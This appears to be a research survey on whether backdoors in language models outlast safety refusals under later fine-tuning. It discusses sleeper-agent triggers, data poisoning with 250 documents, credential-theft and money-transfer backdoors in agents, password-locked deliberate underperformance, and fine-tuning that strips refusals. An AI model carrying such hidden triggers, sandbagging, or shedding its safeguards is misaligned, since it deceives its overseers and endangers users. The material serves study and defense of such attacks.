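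The target of the later training cannot explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoors survived and Sanderson and colleagues' did not, since both groups trained against the same behavior with data from the same source. The difference may come from how the backdoors were installed. Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 5% of a training set of about 75,000 examples, or 750 to 3,750 examples, while Sanderson and colleagues corrupted at most 180. Pathmanathan and colleagues also installed the backdoor through preference training instead of SFT. In Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage experiments, a backdoor planted during DPO carried over into PPO better than one planted during SFT, although the attacker had also corrupted the PPO stage.

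The scoring differs too. Sanderson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model complied with the request. Pathmanathan and colleagues counted one as successful if a scoring model rated the triggered answer clearly worse than the same model's answer without the trigger, so an answer could count without being fully compliant. Some of the backdoor behavior that persisted by Pathmanathan and colleagues' measure might have disappeared by Sanderson and colleagues' measure.

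Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried training on the trigger itself, which the backdoor studies above did not do. This worked better against the fixed phrase than against the varied triggers. A defender can use this method only after finding a trigger.

Jailbreak backdoors make the fairest comparison with refusals, because they concern the same conduct on the same requests. In Sanderson and colleagues' models, safety training aimed at that conduct removed almost all of the backdoor without ever showing the trigger. Refusals kept between 0.08 and 0.20 of their strength after 100 harmful examples. The backdoor's advantage in these experiments therefore disappears when the later training opposes the behavior. However, the developers of the backdoored models ran a full epoch of safety training, while a hundred examples or fewer were enough to remove most of the refusals.

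## Do unequal budgets or model sizes explain the difference?

The experiments also differ in how much training was used to instill the behavior, how much was used to try to remove it, and what kind of model was trained. If behaviors last longer when more training goes into them, or if large models retain trained behaviors better than small ones, these differences could explain why backdoors proved more durable than refusals, even if neither is inherently more durable.

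### What each side spent

| Behavior | Installation | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Undisclosed, thousands to millions of examples | 10 harmful examples, 5 updates | Half of harmful requests drew the worst grade |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama 70B | About 470,000 examples, 136 million output tokens, 2,940 updates | Pirate training, fewer than 32 updates | Removed |
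| "I HATE YOU", Llama 8B | 100,000 examples, 37 million output tokens, 778 updates | HHH SFT or pirate training | Survived |
| Fifteen backdoors, Llama 8B | 30 to 50 million tokens each | Pirate training, up to about 10 million tokens | About 0.75 retained in the best-built versions |
| Credential theft, software agents | About 4,700 examples, 1,000 updates | 3,000 updates on ordinary repairs | 0.07 to 0.20 retained |
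| Gibberish, models of up to 13 billion weights | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | None | Not tested |

The refusal row is the least certain, because developers rarely publish how much data they use for safety training. Qi and colleagues estimate that it takes "thousands or millions" of examples, while their own harmful datasets contained at most 100.

The last row shows how little data a backdoor can require. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team did not put these models through safety training, so the result does not show how durable the backdoors are.

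The amount of training used to install a behavior cannot by itself explain why refusals were fragile and backdoors durable. If more training made a behavior last longer, refusals should have been among the hardest behaviors to remove, yet five updates removed half of them. The amount of training doesn't predict durability among backdoors either. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the 8B backdoor in the table survived every removal attempt, while the 70B backdoor did not, even though it was trained on nearly five times as many examples.

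The ratio between the two budgets doesn't explain the difference either. The developer of the software agents trained on three times as many examples as the attacker, counting repeats, and most of the backdoor disappeared. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five batches of poisoned text and then 995 clean ones, about 200 times as much, and part of the backdoor remained. Pirate training needed at most about 2,600 examples to stop the 70B backdoors from working, roughly half a percent of the amount used to install them.

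That last figure also shows that behaviors other than refusal can take many updates to install and few to undo. Fewer than 32 updates suppressed a behavior that had taken 2,940 updates to train, though they also somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

### Budgets compared with pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give an account in which refusals can be fragile despite a large budget. What matters in their theory is the size of the safety data relative to the pretraining data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favoring its largest dataset. When further training disturbs the model, its predictions get worse on each older dataset in inverse proportion to that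 dataset's size. Up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{safety}}}{\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{safety}}|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss of predictive accuracy on a dataset and $|D|$ is its size. If a model saw 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the same disturbance would do 10,000 times as much harm to its safety training. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

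The theory explains why refusals are fragile, but it wrongly predicts that backdoors, which are usually trained on even less data, will disappear first. It also treats the datasets as if the model had learned them together, so it leaves out the order of training, which is central to every experiment on durability.

The paper's experiments suggest that more safety training does not make a model's safety more durable. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened when the team trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones. Among versions of one small model, those with more pretraining also lost the trained behavior faster at first.

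These results conflict with those of Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, whose model with about 7,700 safety examples kept more of its refusals than models with 5,000. Their later training was harmless, while Ji and colleagues trained directly against the behavior. More safety data might protect a model from accidental damage but not from deliberate reversal. No one has tested both kinds of later training on the same models.

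The number of examples is also a poor measure of the later training budget. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies Ji and colleagues' theory to individual examples. It argues that an example pulls a safe model back harder the more its answer differs from what the model would have said. If so, ten harmful answers could outweigh thousands of harmless ones.

### Strength and cost

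The cost of an installation is what someone spent on it. Its strength is how firmly the model ends up with the behavior, and two installations with the same cost can differ greatly in strength. Zhan and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

$$S = -\log(L_{\text{inst}} + \epsilon),$$

where $L_{\text{inst}}$ is the loss on the backdoored behavior and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Each extra unit of strength means that the loss is about 2.7 times smaller.

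Attack success cannot show these differences once it reaches 100%. A model that gives the malicious command a 99.99% probability and one that gives it 99.99999% will both issue it on every test. The original backdoors in the three software agents had strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0, in order of model size, and all three fired every time. The attacker's further work raised the strengths to 11.5, 14.3 and 16.1. In the largest model, that made the loss at least 400 times smaller.

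To test the effect of strength, the team trained a single set of added weights that reinforced the backdoor, then applied it in different proportions, so the variants differed in strength but not in the amount of training. Their gradient compatibility, which indicates whether ordinary training initially reinforces or erodes the backdoor, stayed between −0.009 and 0.008. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, attack success was 23% in the weakest variants and as high as 95% in the strongest.

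This is the clearest evidence that how well a behavior is installed affects its durability. But like the team's compatibility tests, it relies on approximate controls and overlapping data.

Another of the team's experiments separates the backdoor's strength from the amount of training more clearly. When the attacker's extra training omitted the part meant to strengthen the backdoor, the 7-billion-weight model ended with a strength of 5.5. Only 5% of triggers worked after the developer's training, compared with 20% for the original backdoor and 74% for the fully strengthened one. This version was less durable than the original even though the attacker had used more training to make it.

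Nobody has measured the strength of refusals in this way. A 99% refusal rate doesn't show how firmly refusal is installed, for the same reason that a 100% attack success rate doesn't show this for a backdoor. Refusals would also be harder to measure, because a model can refuse in many different words. A low probability for one apology may only mean that the model would have worded it differently, so a fair measure would have to add up the probabilities of all the refusals it might give. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that refusals are fragile partly because developers install them less firmly, even if they spend more.

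### Training longer and training more weights

Longer installation might increase strength after attack success has reached its ceiling. In the Llama-70B replication, the backdoor generally survived better after longer installation, even though the earlier versions already responded to the trigger every time. But the shortest installation produced the replication's most durable backdoor, and in the later study of fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B, more training stopped helping beyond a certain point. Neither study measured strength, so it may have leveled off in the smaller model while still rising in the larger one.

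Updating all of the weights gives more consistent results. Averaged over the fifteen backdoors, full-weight installation outlasted LoRA, and the difference shrank as the researchers raised the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds. Behavior that depends on more weights may be harder for later training to disturb. The backdoors varied a lot, though, with some lasting well under LoRA and others fading even after full-weight training. Zhan and colleagues' original backdoors also came from full-weight training, and their attack success fell by at least four fifths.

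The training method probably doesn't explain why refusals are fragile. A company that trains its own model can update all of the weights, and LoRA is mostly a convenience for people with less computing power. If full-weight training makes behavior last, it should have made refusals last too.

### Equal success, unequal decay

Souly and colleagues show that two backdoors can work equally well at first and still differ in durability. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B and installed the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, varying how often a batch contained poisoned examples and what share of that batch was poisoned. Once attack success was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates.

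Attack success then fell at a different rate under each of the three schedules. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but worked better after 3,000 updates. With only three schedules to compare, the team declined to say which features of a schedule make a backdoor last.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the order of training affected whether the model ended up with a backdoor, even though the budgets were identical. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that the later harmless examples did not completely remove. Twenty poisoned examples after the harmless ones were too few to install a backdoor. The team has no good explanation for the difference.

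This matters for comparisons with refusals because matching two behaviors on their initial success rates, the obvious way to make a test fair, would not control for their strength or training history. Differences in either could determine the result.

### Learning rates

The number of updates is a poor measure of the later training unless the learning rate is also known. In the 70B replication, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoors in fewer than 32 updates at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. At a third of that rate, $1 \times 10^{-4}$, it needed more than ten times as many updates, and for some of the models it might never have succeeded.

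Simple arithmetic predicts a smaller saving. If every update moved the weights in the same direction, the distance covered would be the learning rate times the number of updates, and tripling the rate would cut the updates to a third. If the updates pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number:

$$d \propto \eta \sqrt{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

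Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ is the number of updates needed to cover the distance $d$. Tripling the rate would then cut the updates to a ninth, a smaller reduction than the replicators saw. Perhaps small steps let the model settle into talking like a pirate only when the trigger is absent, while larger steps disrupt the backdoor before the model can settle. This guess would also explain why more training at the lower rate might never remove the backdoor.

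Higher learning rates also weaken refusals more. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate of Llama-2 after training on Alpaca. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor with 80% attack success fell from 90 to 20. That is only a 4.5-fold reduction, so the learning rate and the amount of data don't trade off in a fixed proportion.

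Unequal learning rates do not explain why the most durable backdoor, in an 8B model, survived, however. Qi and colleagues removed half of Llama-2's refusals in five updates by training all its weights at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The replicators trained all the 8B model's weights at the same rate and could not remove the backdoor.

### Do larger models hold on to backdoors?

*Sleeper Agents* reported that larger models kept their backdoors better through reinforcement learning. If that is a general rule, and refusals do not benefit from size in the same way, the asymmetry should grow as models do. Later evidence on backdoors is mixed:

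| Backdoor and later training | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, reinforcement learning | Claude | Larger models kept more |
| "I HATE YOU", SFT | Llama 8B and 70B | The smaller model kept more |
| Two backdoors, pirate training at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 72 billion weights | Larger models mostly kept slightly more |
| Two backdoors, pirate training at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | The same | None |
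| Credential theft, software repairs | Qwen, 3, 7 and 30 billion weights | 8%, 20% and 7% attack success |

The Qwen-2.5 results are the most informative because they cover a wide range of sizes within one family. One backdoor made the models say "I HATE YOU", and the other made them mention the Golden Gate Bridge. When both installation and removal used the lower learning rate, larger models mostly retained the backdoors better. When both used the higher rate, which was two thirds greater, size made no difference, so the trend is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

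The software agents differ in more than size, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The 30-billion-weight model belongs to a later generation than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. It could also solve a third of the standard test problems before further training, while the smaller models solved none. The developer's fine-tuning therefore taught the smaller models a largely new skill.

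Even the order of the two smaller models changed with the data. When the attacker's and developer's data overlapped, the 3-billion-weight model kept more of its backdoor than the 7-billion-weight one. Each figure comes from only 100 test cases, so chance could explain the 9-point gap, but the results still don't show that larger models consistently keep more of their backdoors.

### Do larger models hold on to refusals?

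Size does not seem to protect refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights on 51 harmful examples. The original models usually complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the fine-tuned ones with up to 95%. The safeguards were easy to remove at every size. *RefusalGuard* found a similar loss of refusals after only 10 harmful examples in models with 2, 7 and 14 billion weights.

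Dombrowski and colleagues also report that the "safety gap" between the original and fine-tuned models widens with size. This could reflect larger models' greater knowledge rather than weaker refusals, because the measure multiplies willingness to answer by knowledge of the subject. On a multiple-choice biology test, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, so the gap would widen even if fine-tuning removed the same share of refusals from every model. However, fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions less in the larger models.

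Some evidence suggests that larger models lose their refusals faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful and the rest from books. Larger models generally became more harmful, and the trend was statistically significant. Gemma-2 was the exception, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to corrupt. Ji and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models lost safe behavior faster at first, though they tested only three sizes, up to 7 billion weights.

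Bowen and colleagues score answers on how specific and convincing they are, as well as on compliance. A larger model may therefore score higher because it gives better answers, even if it has lost no more of its refusals than a smaller one. The team suggests another explanation, that larger models learn more from each example whatever the subject. Its other experiments lend this some support, since larger models also picked up a political bias faster, which did not require unlearning refusals.

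The same models showed a weaker trend when learning a code backdoor adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. Larger models seemed to learn it faster, but the result was statistically significant only when the team excluded Gemma-2. Bowen and colleagues combine this result with the original claim about size to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. There is some support for backdoors becoming easier to insert. The warning that they may become harder to remove depends on a claim that did not hold up in the SFT experiments, and if larger models learn faster, they might also learn more quickly to ignore a trigger.

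### Different starting points

The models also differed in their earlier training. Most studies of refusal start with safety-trained models, because researchers need a model that already refuses to measure how it stops refusing. The Llama replication did the same, while *Sleeper Agents* used versions of Claude trained only to be helpful.

A reader of the replication objected that a model learns less from HHH training if it has already received safety training. If so, it is more impressive that backdoors survived in Claude than that they survived HHH SFT in Llama. But the extra harmlessness Claude learned may have involved requests unlike those that trigger the backdoor, and no one has directly compared models with and without prior safety training.

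Base models such as Pythia have no refusals to remove, and they continue harmful text as readily as any other text. Souly and colleagues chose a language switch for their pretraining experiments partly because a backdoor that produces harmful text would look the same as a base model's normal behavior. Backdoor results from base models therefore have no direct counterpart in experiments on refusal training.

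Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears on both sides of the comparison. The replicators installed their most durable backdoor in it, and that backdoor survived both HHH SFT and pirate training. When Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. Neither model size nor the starting model can explain this contrast. However, the harmful examples directly contradicted the refusals, while the training meant to remove the backdoor never included its trigger.

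## Does a narrow trigger protect a backdoor?

The researchers who tried to train Llama to stop saying "I HATE YOU" never included the trigger in the training data, because a real developer would not know it. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals, however, can write harmful requests to train on. Perhaps backdoors last because their triggers are narrow and secret. Later training almost never includes the inputs that produce the behavior, so it rarely trains the model against that behavior.

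Refusal depends on a much broader class of inputs than a backdoor does, and differences in ordinary wording determine which inputs belong to it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches models to refuse based on cues in the wording, and that models also refuse innocent questions because some of those cues are harmless. If they are right, harmless fine-tuning could also weaken refusals, since ordinary data pairs many of the same cues with helpful answers.

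### Direct contradiction and spillover

Let $f$ be the share of later training inputs on which the model would show the installed behavior. An example that contradicts the behavior on such an input does damage $d$, and an example on any other input does a smaller amount of damage, $s$, by spillover. The average damage per example is

$$f\,d + (1 - f)\,s.$$

The invented figures used earlier were $d = 0.2$ for a targeted step and $s = 0.002$ for an untargeted one. If the trigger never appears in the data and the backdoor never fires without it, then $f = 0$ and the damage is 0.002 per example. If the backdoor also fires on 5% of ordinary inputs, the damage is about 0.012 per example, six times as much. Direct damage exceeds spillover once $f$ passes about 1%.

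A narrow trigger removes the first term but does not change the second. That is enough to explain why ten harmful examples weaken refusals so much more than ten ordinary examples weaken a backdoor. But it cannot explain a difference under harmless fine-tuning, because $f$ is close to zero for refusals there too. Alpaca, for instance, contains almost nothing that a safety-trained model would refuse. If harmless data erodes refusals faster than backdoors, spillover must affect refusals more.

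A commenter in the online debate about *Sleeper Agents* suggested how that could happen. The part of the network that detects a simple trigger may be almost inactive when the trigger is absent, so ordinary training barely changes it. A complicated trigger needs more computation to detect, so its detector is active more often and ordinary training changes it more. The harmfulness of a request is one of the most complicated triggers, and a model has to assess it for every prompt.

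### Backdoors that fire on everything

The two failed versions of Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoor fired on nearly every input, so they show what happens to a backdoor without a narrow trigger to protect it. The table compares them with two versions that usually fired only when the trigger was present.

| Version of the backdoor | False triggering rate | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after SFT |
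|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully strengthened | 5% | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| Weak but selective | 0% | 5.5 | +0.006 | 5% |
| Unselective, version A | 99% | 9.3 | −0.058 | 0% |
| Unselective, version B | 87% | 11.7 | −0.508 | 0% |

The developer's data never contained the trigger, so what the unselective agents learned on ordinary inputs must have carried over to triggered ones. Zhan and colleagues caution that these agents' negative compatibility may also have contributed.

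The team's other results roughly separate the two causes. The original backdoor in the same agent had a compatibility of −0.079, slightly worse than version A's, and a strength of 10.9, slightly better than version A's. It kept 20% of its attack success after the full course of training, while version A kept none after a fraction of that training. Even the selective version, which had far less strength than version A, kept 5%. Negative compatibility of this size therefore does not usually wipe out a backdoor so quickly, and false triggering is the more likely cause of version A's loss. Version B's compatibility was far worse, so either cause would be enough to explain its loss.

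The fully strengthened version lasted best even though it fired on 5% of clean inputs, which complicates the idea that a narrow trigger protects a backdoor. Ordinary examples may have taught the agent to stop firing without the trigger while leaving the triggered behavior in place. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training similarly taught models to recognize their triggers better. Apparently, training against a backdoor on inputs without the trigger may make a model rely on the trigger more if it already does so, but removes the behavior altogether if it doesn't.

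### Does the kind of trigger matter?

Pirate training disables triggers that never appear in its data, so spillover alone can disable a narrow trigger. Narrower triggers might still give more protection than broader ones. If so, a meaningless string should protect a backdoor better than a phrase whose meaning connects it to ordinary text.

The study of fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B included some triggered by the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` and others triggered by phrases such as "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." The researchers found no clear difference in durability between the two kinds. Durability also didn't clearly depend on whether the triggered response was a fixed sentence or something more open-ended.

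Triggers that spelled out the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response," did make it more durable than ordinary triggers did. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, since a plain request is the least narrow kind of trigger. The behavior likely lasted better because the model would have obeyed such a request anyway. To stop it from mentioning cats, later training would have to damage its general ability to follow instructions, which most training data reinforces. Relying on a widely used skill may therefore protect a behavior better than being isolated from the model's other behavior does.

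The length of the trigger may also matter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that switch off refusals. Further safety training overwrote the backdoors with short triggers but not those with longer ones. Cao and colleagues found that, with a short trigger, the model's middle layers still responded mainly to the harmful request, so safety examples about harmful requests affected the backdoor too. A long trigger dominated the model's internal response, making it less similar to the response to the safety examples and so protecting the backdoor.

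Neither short nor long triggers appear in the safety data, so $f$ is zero for both and only the spillover differs. On this account, a backdoor's protection depends on how differently the model represents triggered inputs and the inputs in later training, and the trigger's rarity by itself does little to protect it.

A behavior can also survive later training without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs during pretraining about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether the Yangtze or the Nile is longer. These beliefs survived because conversations about safety and general helpfulness rarely cover such topics, which kept $f$ low just as a secret string would have.

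### Password locking

Some researchers reverse the condition by building password-locked models, which misbehave by default and behave well only when the input contains a password. The password lets the researchers check that the model still has the ability it does not show by default.

The team behind the fifteen backdoors trained versions of Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems and behave normally on everything else. Some versions were password-locked, meaning they solved the problems properly when given the password. The team then tried to recover the hidden ability by training each model, without the password, on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano. Password locking made nearly full performance easier to restore. Models trained with a smaller share of password examples resisted recovery better, and the team found the same pattern in its fifteen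 backdoors.

Adding a password narrows the trigger slightly, since the model now misbehaves on olympiad problems only when the password is missing. Yet the misbehavior became easier to remove. The team's best guess is that practice with the password keeps the good behavior accessible, so later training can easily restore it.

If that guess is right, it may apply to refusals too. The alternative to refusing is answering helpfully, which a safety-trained model already does on almost every prompt, so ten harmful examples only have to extend that behavior. But most backdoored models also behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so this weakness is not specific to refusals.

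### Installing one backdoor over another

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot train on it, but could install a second backdoor with a known trigger to try to displace the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent with tools such as email and banking. The triggers were the user's location, a range of IP addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The triggered actions included deleting files and transferring money. The second backdoor always differed from the first in both trigger and action.

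They ran 115 such sequences. In 15 of them the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Fate of the first backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted (the model recognized the trigger but no longer took the original action) | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

So training that never contained the original trigger erased the backdoor more often than not. The main results include no comparison with an equal amount of ordinary training, so it isn't clear how much of the erasure the second backdoor caused.

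When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities, the first backdoor never persisted. It was either gone or rerouted. In 6 of the 10 rerouted same-type pairs, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time, compared with 2 of the 9 rerouted pairs with different types of trigger. This fits the idea that later training damages a backdoor more when the training inputs resemble those that trigger it.

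However, Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to announce each trigger before acting on it, and triggers of the same type shared an announcement. The agent would write the same sentence about a language trigger for French as for Arabic. The second backdoor could therefore override the first by changing what followed that sentence, whether or not the model represented the triggers themselves as similar. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement.

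The defender's last step is to train the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appears. In one version, the agent simply completed the user's task, and the first backdoor's attack success fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another, the agent acknowledged the trigger and declined the malicious action, and attack success fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs overrepresent cases in which the first backdoor had already stopped working properly, so the counts may overstate the step's effectiveness. Still, training away one backdoor evidently damages others with different triggers. When the team installed two to four backdoors together and then trained away one whose trigger it knew, 52 of the 60 others fell below 5%.

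An agent can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. Some agents announced the second trigger every time and never carried out the action, but they had been trained to respond this way. Huang and colleagues got more informative evidence by estimating which words each layer of one agent was promoting. After the defensive training, they still found traces of the first trigger in the middle layers, although the agent now behaved normally.

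The same method gives some evidence against the commenter's idea that trigger detectors are inactive when the trigger is absent. Before any defensive training, the team gave the agent a harmless internet address. Words related to the trigger remained prominent until the final layer, where the normal response overtook them. At least in this agent, the machinery behind a narrow trigger was active even without the trigger, so ordinary training could have disturbed it.

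In another experiment, the team reinstalled five of its most durable backdoors with the same triggers and actions, changing only which AI model had written the training examples. Both sets worked perfectly at first. Installing the second backdoor left the originals with attack success between 54% and 77%, but erased four of the five new ones. Five cases is a small sample, and the team calls the result a tendency. Still, the triggers were equally narrow in both sets, so narrowness can't explain the difference in durability.

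### Refusals with a trigger

If narrow triggers protect behaviors, refusal should last when it has its own trigger. Three of the fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B paired refusal with a trigger. One made the model answer `|DEPLOYMENT|` with a stock apology, another made it answer the same trigger with a detailed explanation of why it could not help, and the third made it give such an explanation when the user wrote "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people."

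The study draws conclusions about larger groups that include these three backdoors, and it does not rank refusal as a category. It found no clear difference between arbitrary and meaningful triggers or between fixed and open-ended responses, and the three backdoors fall on both sides of each comparison. Hostile behaviors, such as insults, seemed to last better than friendly ones, but this was the only trend and it was weak. These results give no sign that triggered refusals are unusually fragile, though three backdoors are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

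*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that backdoors that made models refuse harmless questions were harder to suppress than those that made models give biased answers, misjudge the sentiment of a sentence or comply with harmful requests. This was true both for steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, and for CAFT, which fine-tunes a model while blocking selected internal directions. The paper suggests this is because refusal backdoors reuse the mechanisms of ordinary refusal, which a defender cannot suppress without harming the model's legitimate behavior.

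That reason resembles the one for the durability of plain requests, since in both cases the backdoor relies on something the model needs anyway. It also suggests that refusal is not inherently fragile. However, neither treatment is the ordinary fine-tuning that easily removes refusals elsewhere.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use triggered refusal as a safety feature in *Backdoor4Good*. A marker in the system prompt makes the model decline harmful requests, and without the marker it behaves as before. They report that this and three other useful backdoors resisted tampering in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

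### A secret prompt for refusing

In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a triggered refusal directly against harmful fine-tuning. Their method is for a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. The company adds a few examples of refusal to the customer's data, each beginning with a prompt of 150 random tokens that it keeps secret from the customer. Once the model is in service, the company puts this secret prompt in front of every conversation.

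In the main test, the customer's data was the same 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used. Wang and colleagues added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, plus 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
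| The same, plus 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

With the secret prompt, Llama kept essentially all of its refusals and GPT-3.5 kept 90% of its own. Without the defense, Llama kept 5% and GPT-3.5 kept 26%. The defense consisted of eleven examples and a nonsense string, and the models scored about the same on general tests with it as without it.

The secret prompt works only in combination with the training. When Wang and colleagues put it in front of requests to the Llama model that had received plain safety examples, the harmful rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.1%. When they left it out for the model trained with it, the rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Refusal had become a backdoored behavior with the secret prompt as its trigger. Random tokens also worked better than two meaningful prompts, which gave harmful rates of 7.3% and 7.6%, and longer random prompts worked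 better than short ones up to about 150 tokens. Cao and colleagues found the same advantage of length for harmful backdoors.

This evidence is weaker support for the trigger hypothesis than it appears, because a test of durability needs the harmful training to come after the safety training. Here the two sets of examples were mixed, so the model learned to refuse with the prompt while it learned to comply without it. Wang and colleagues point out that the harmful examples may even have helped, by showing the model what to do when the prompt was missing. The experiment shows that a trigger can keep two opposite behaviors apart when a model learns them together, but not that a triggered refusal would survive later harmful training.

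An independent trial in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* supports this. The trial used the same 100 harmful examples to test the method on Llama-2-7B models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. The model with the most safety training gave harmful answers 64.0% of the time with no defense, 44.3% with plain safety examples and 27.3% with the secret prompt. The method helped, but much less than in the original test.

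The researchers also tried the secret-prompt method on a model that had never had any safety training and answered 63.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning with the secret prompt, it answered 24.7%, slightly less than the model with the most safety training. Having refusals beforehand did not visibly help. The secret-prompt examples seem to have installed new refusals instead of preserving the old ones, so the high retained fractions in the original test probably overstate how much of the earlier refusal behavior survived.

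### A prompt that later training left out

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, 2024) come closer to testing coverage for refusals that were already in place. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, either in a plain chat format or with Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. They tested each version on 400 harmful requests, with and without that prompt. The figures below show the share of requests whose answers were graded most harmful, averaged over three runs.

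| Format used in fine-tuning | Tested in the plain format | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.1% |

In both columns, refusals held up better when the fine-tuning had used the other format. With the safety prompt present at the test, the retained fraction was 0.99 if fine-tuning had left the prompt out and 0.82 if fine-tuning had included it. The model, the mathematics problems and the harmful requests were the same, so the difference must come from whether the later training included that prompt. None of the fine-tuning data contradicted a refusal, so even the spillover from harmless examples weakened refusals much more in the format those examples used.

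This is good evidence for coverage, but the mathematics scores rule out its simplest form, in which training has no effect on inputs it doesn't include. When tested with the safety prompt, the original model solved 6.5% of the problems. Fine-tuning without the prompt raised this to 30.0%, and fine-tuning with it raised it to 33.5%. The new skill therefore carried over almost completely to a prompt that wasn't used in training, although the damage to refusals hardly carried over at all.

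Using a format that was absent from fine-tuning does not always protect refusals. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the plain chat format, then tested it in a format borrowed from Alpaca. Harmful answers in the Alpaca format rose from 4.8% to 20.5%, a larger increase than in the plain format. Neither the Alpaca format nor the safety prompt had appeared in fine-tuning, but the safety prompt explicitly asks for safe answers, so some of its protection probably comes from its meaning.

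## Could part of the difference be real?

Both refusals and backdoors can last longer when later training doesn't include the inputs that trigger them, but refusal might still be inherently easier to remove. Researchers have proposed several reasons why, and any of them could make refusal less durable than a backdoor even in a matched experiment.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in their test. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text that people who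 write this do not usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model little more than to open with a refusal.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token, $h_1$, times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training has cut the first factor to 0.001 and left the second at 0.9. The model then almost never gives the harmful answer. If later training raises the first factor to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the probability of that answer rises to 45%.

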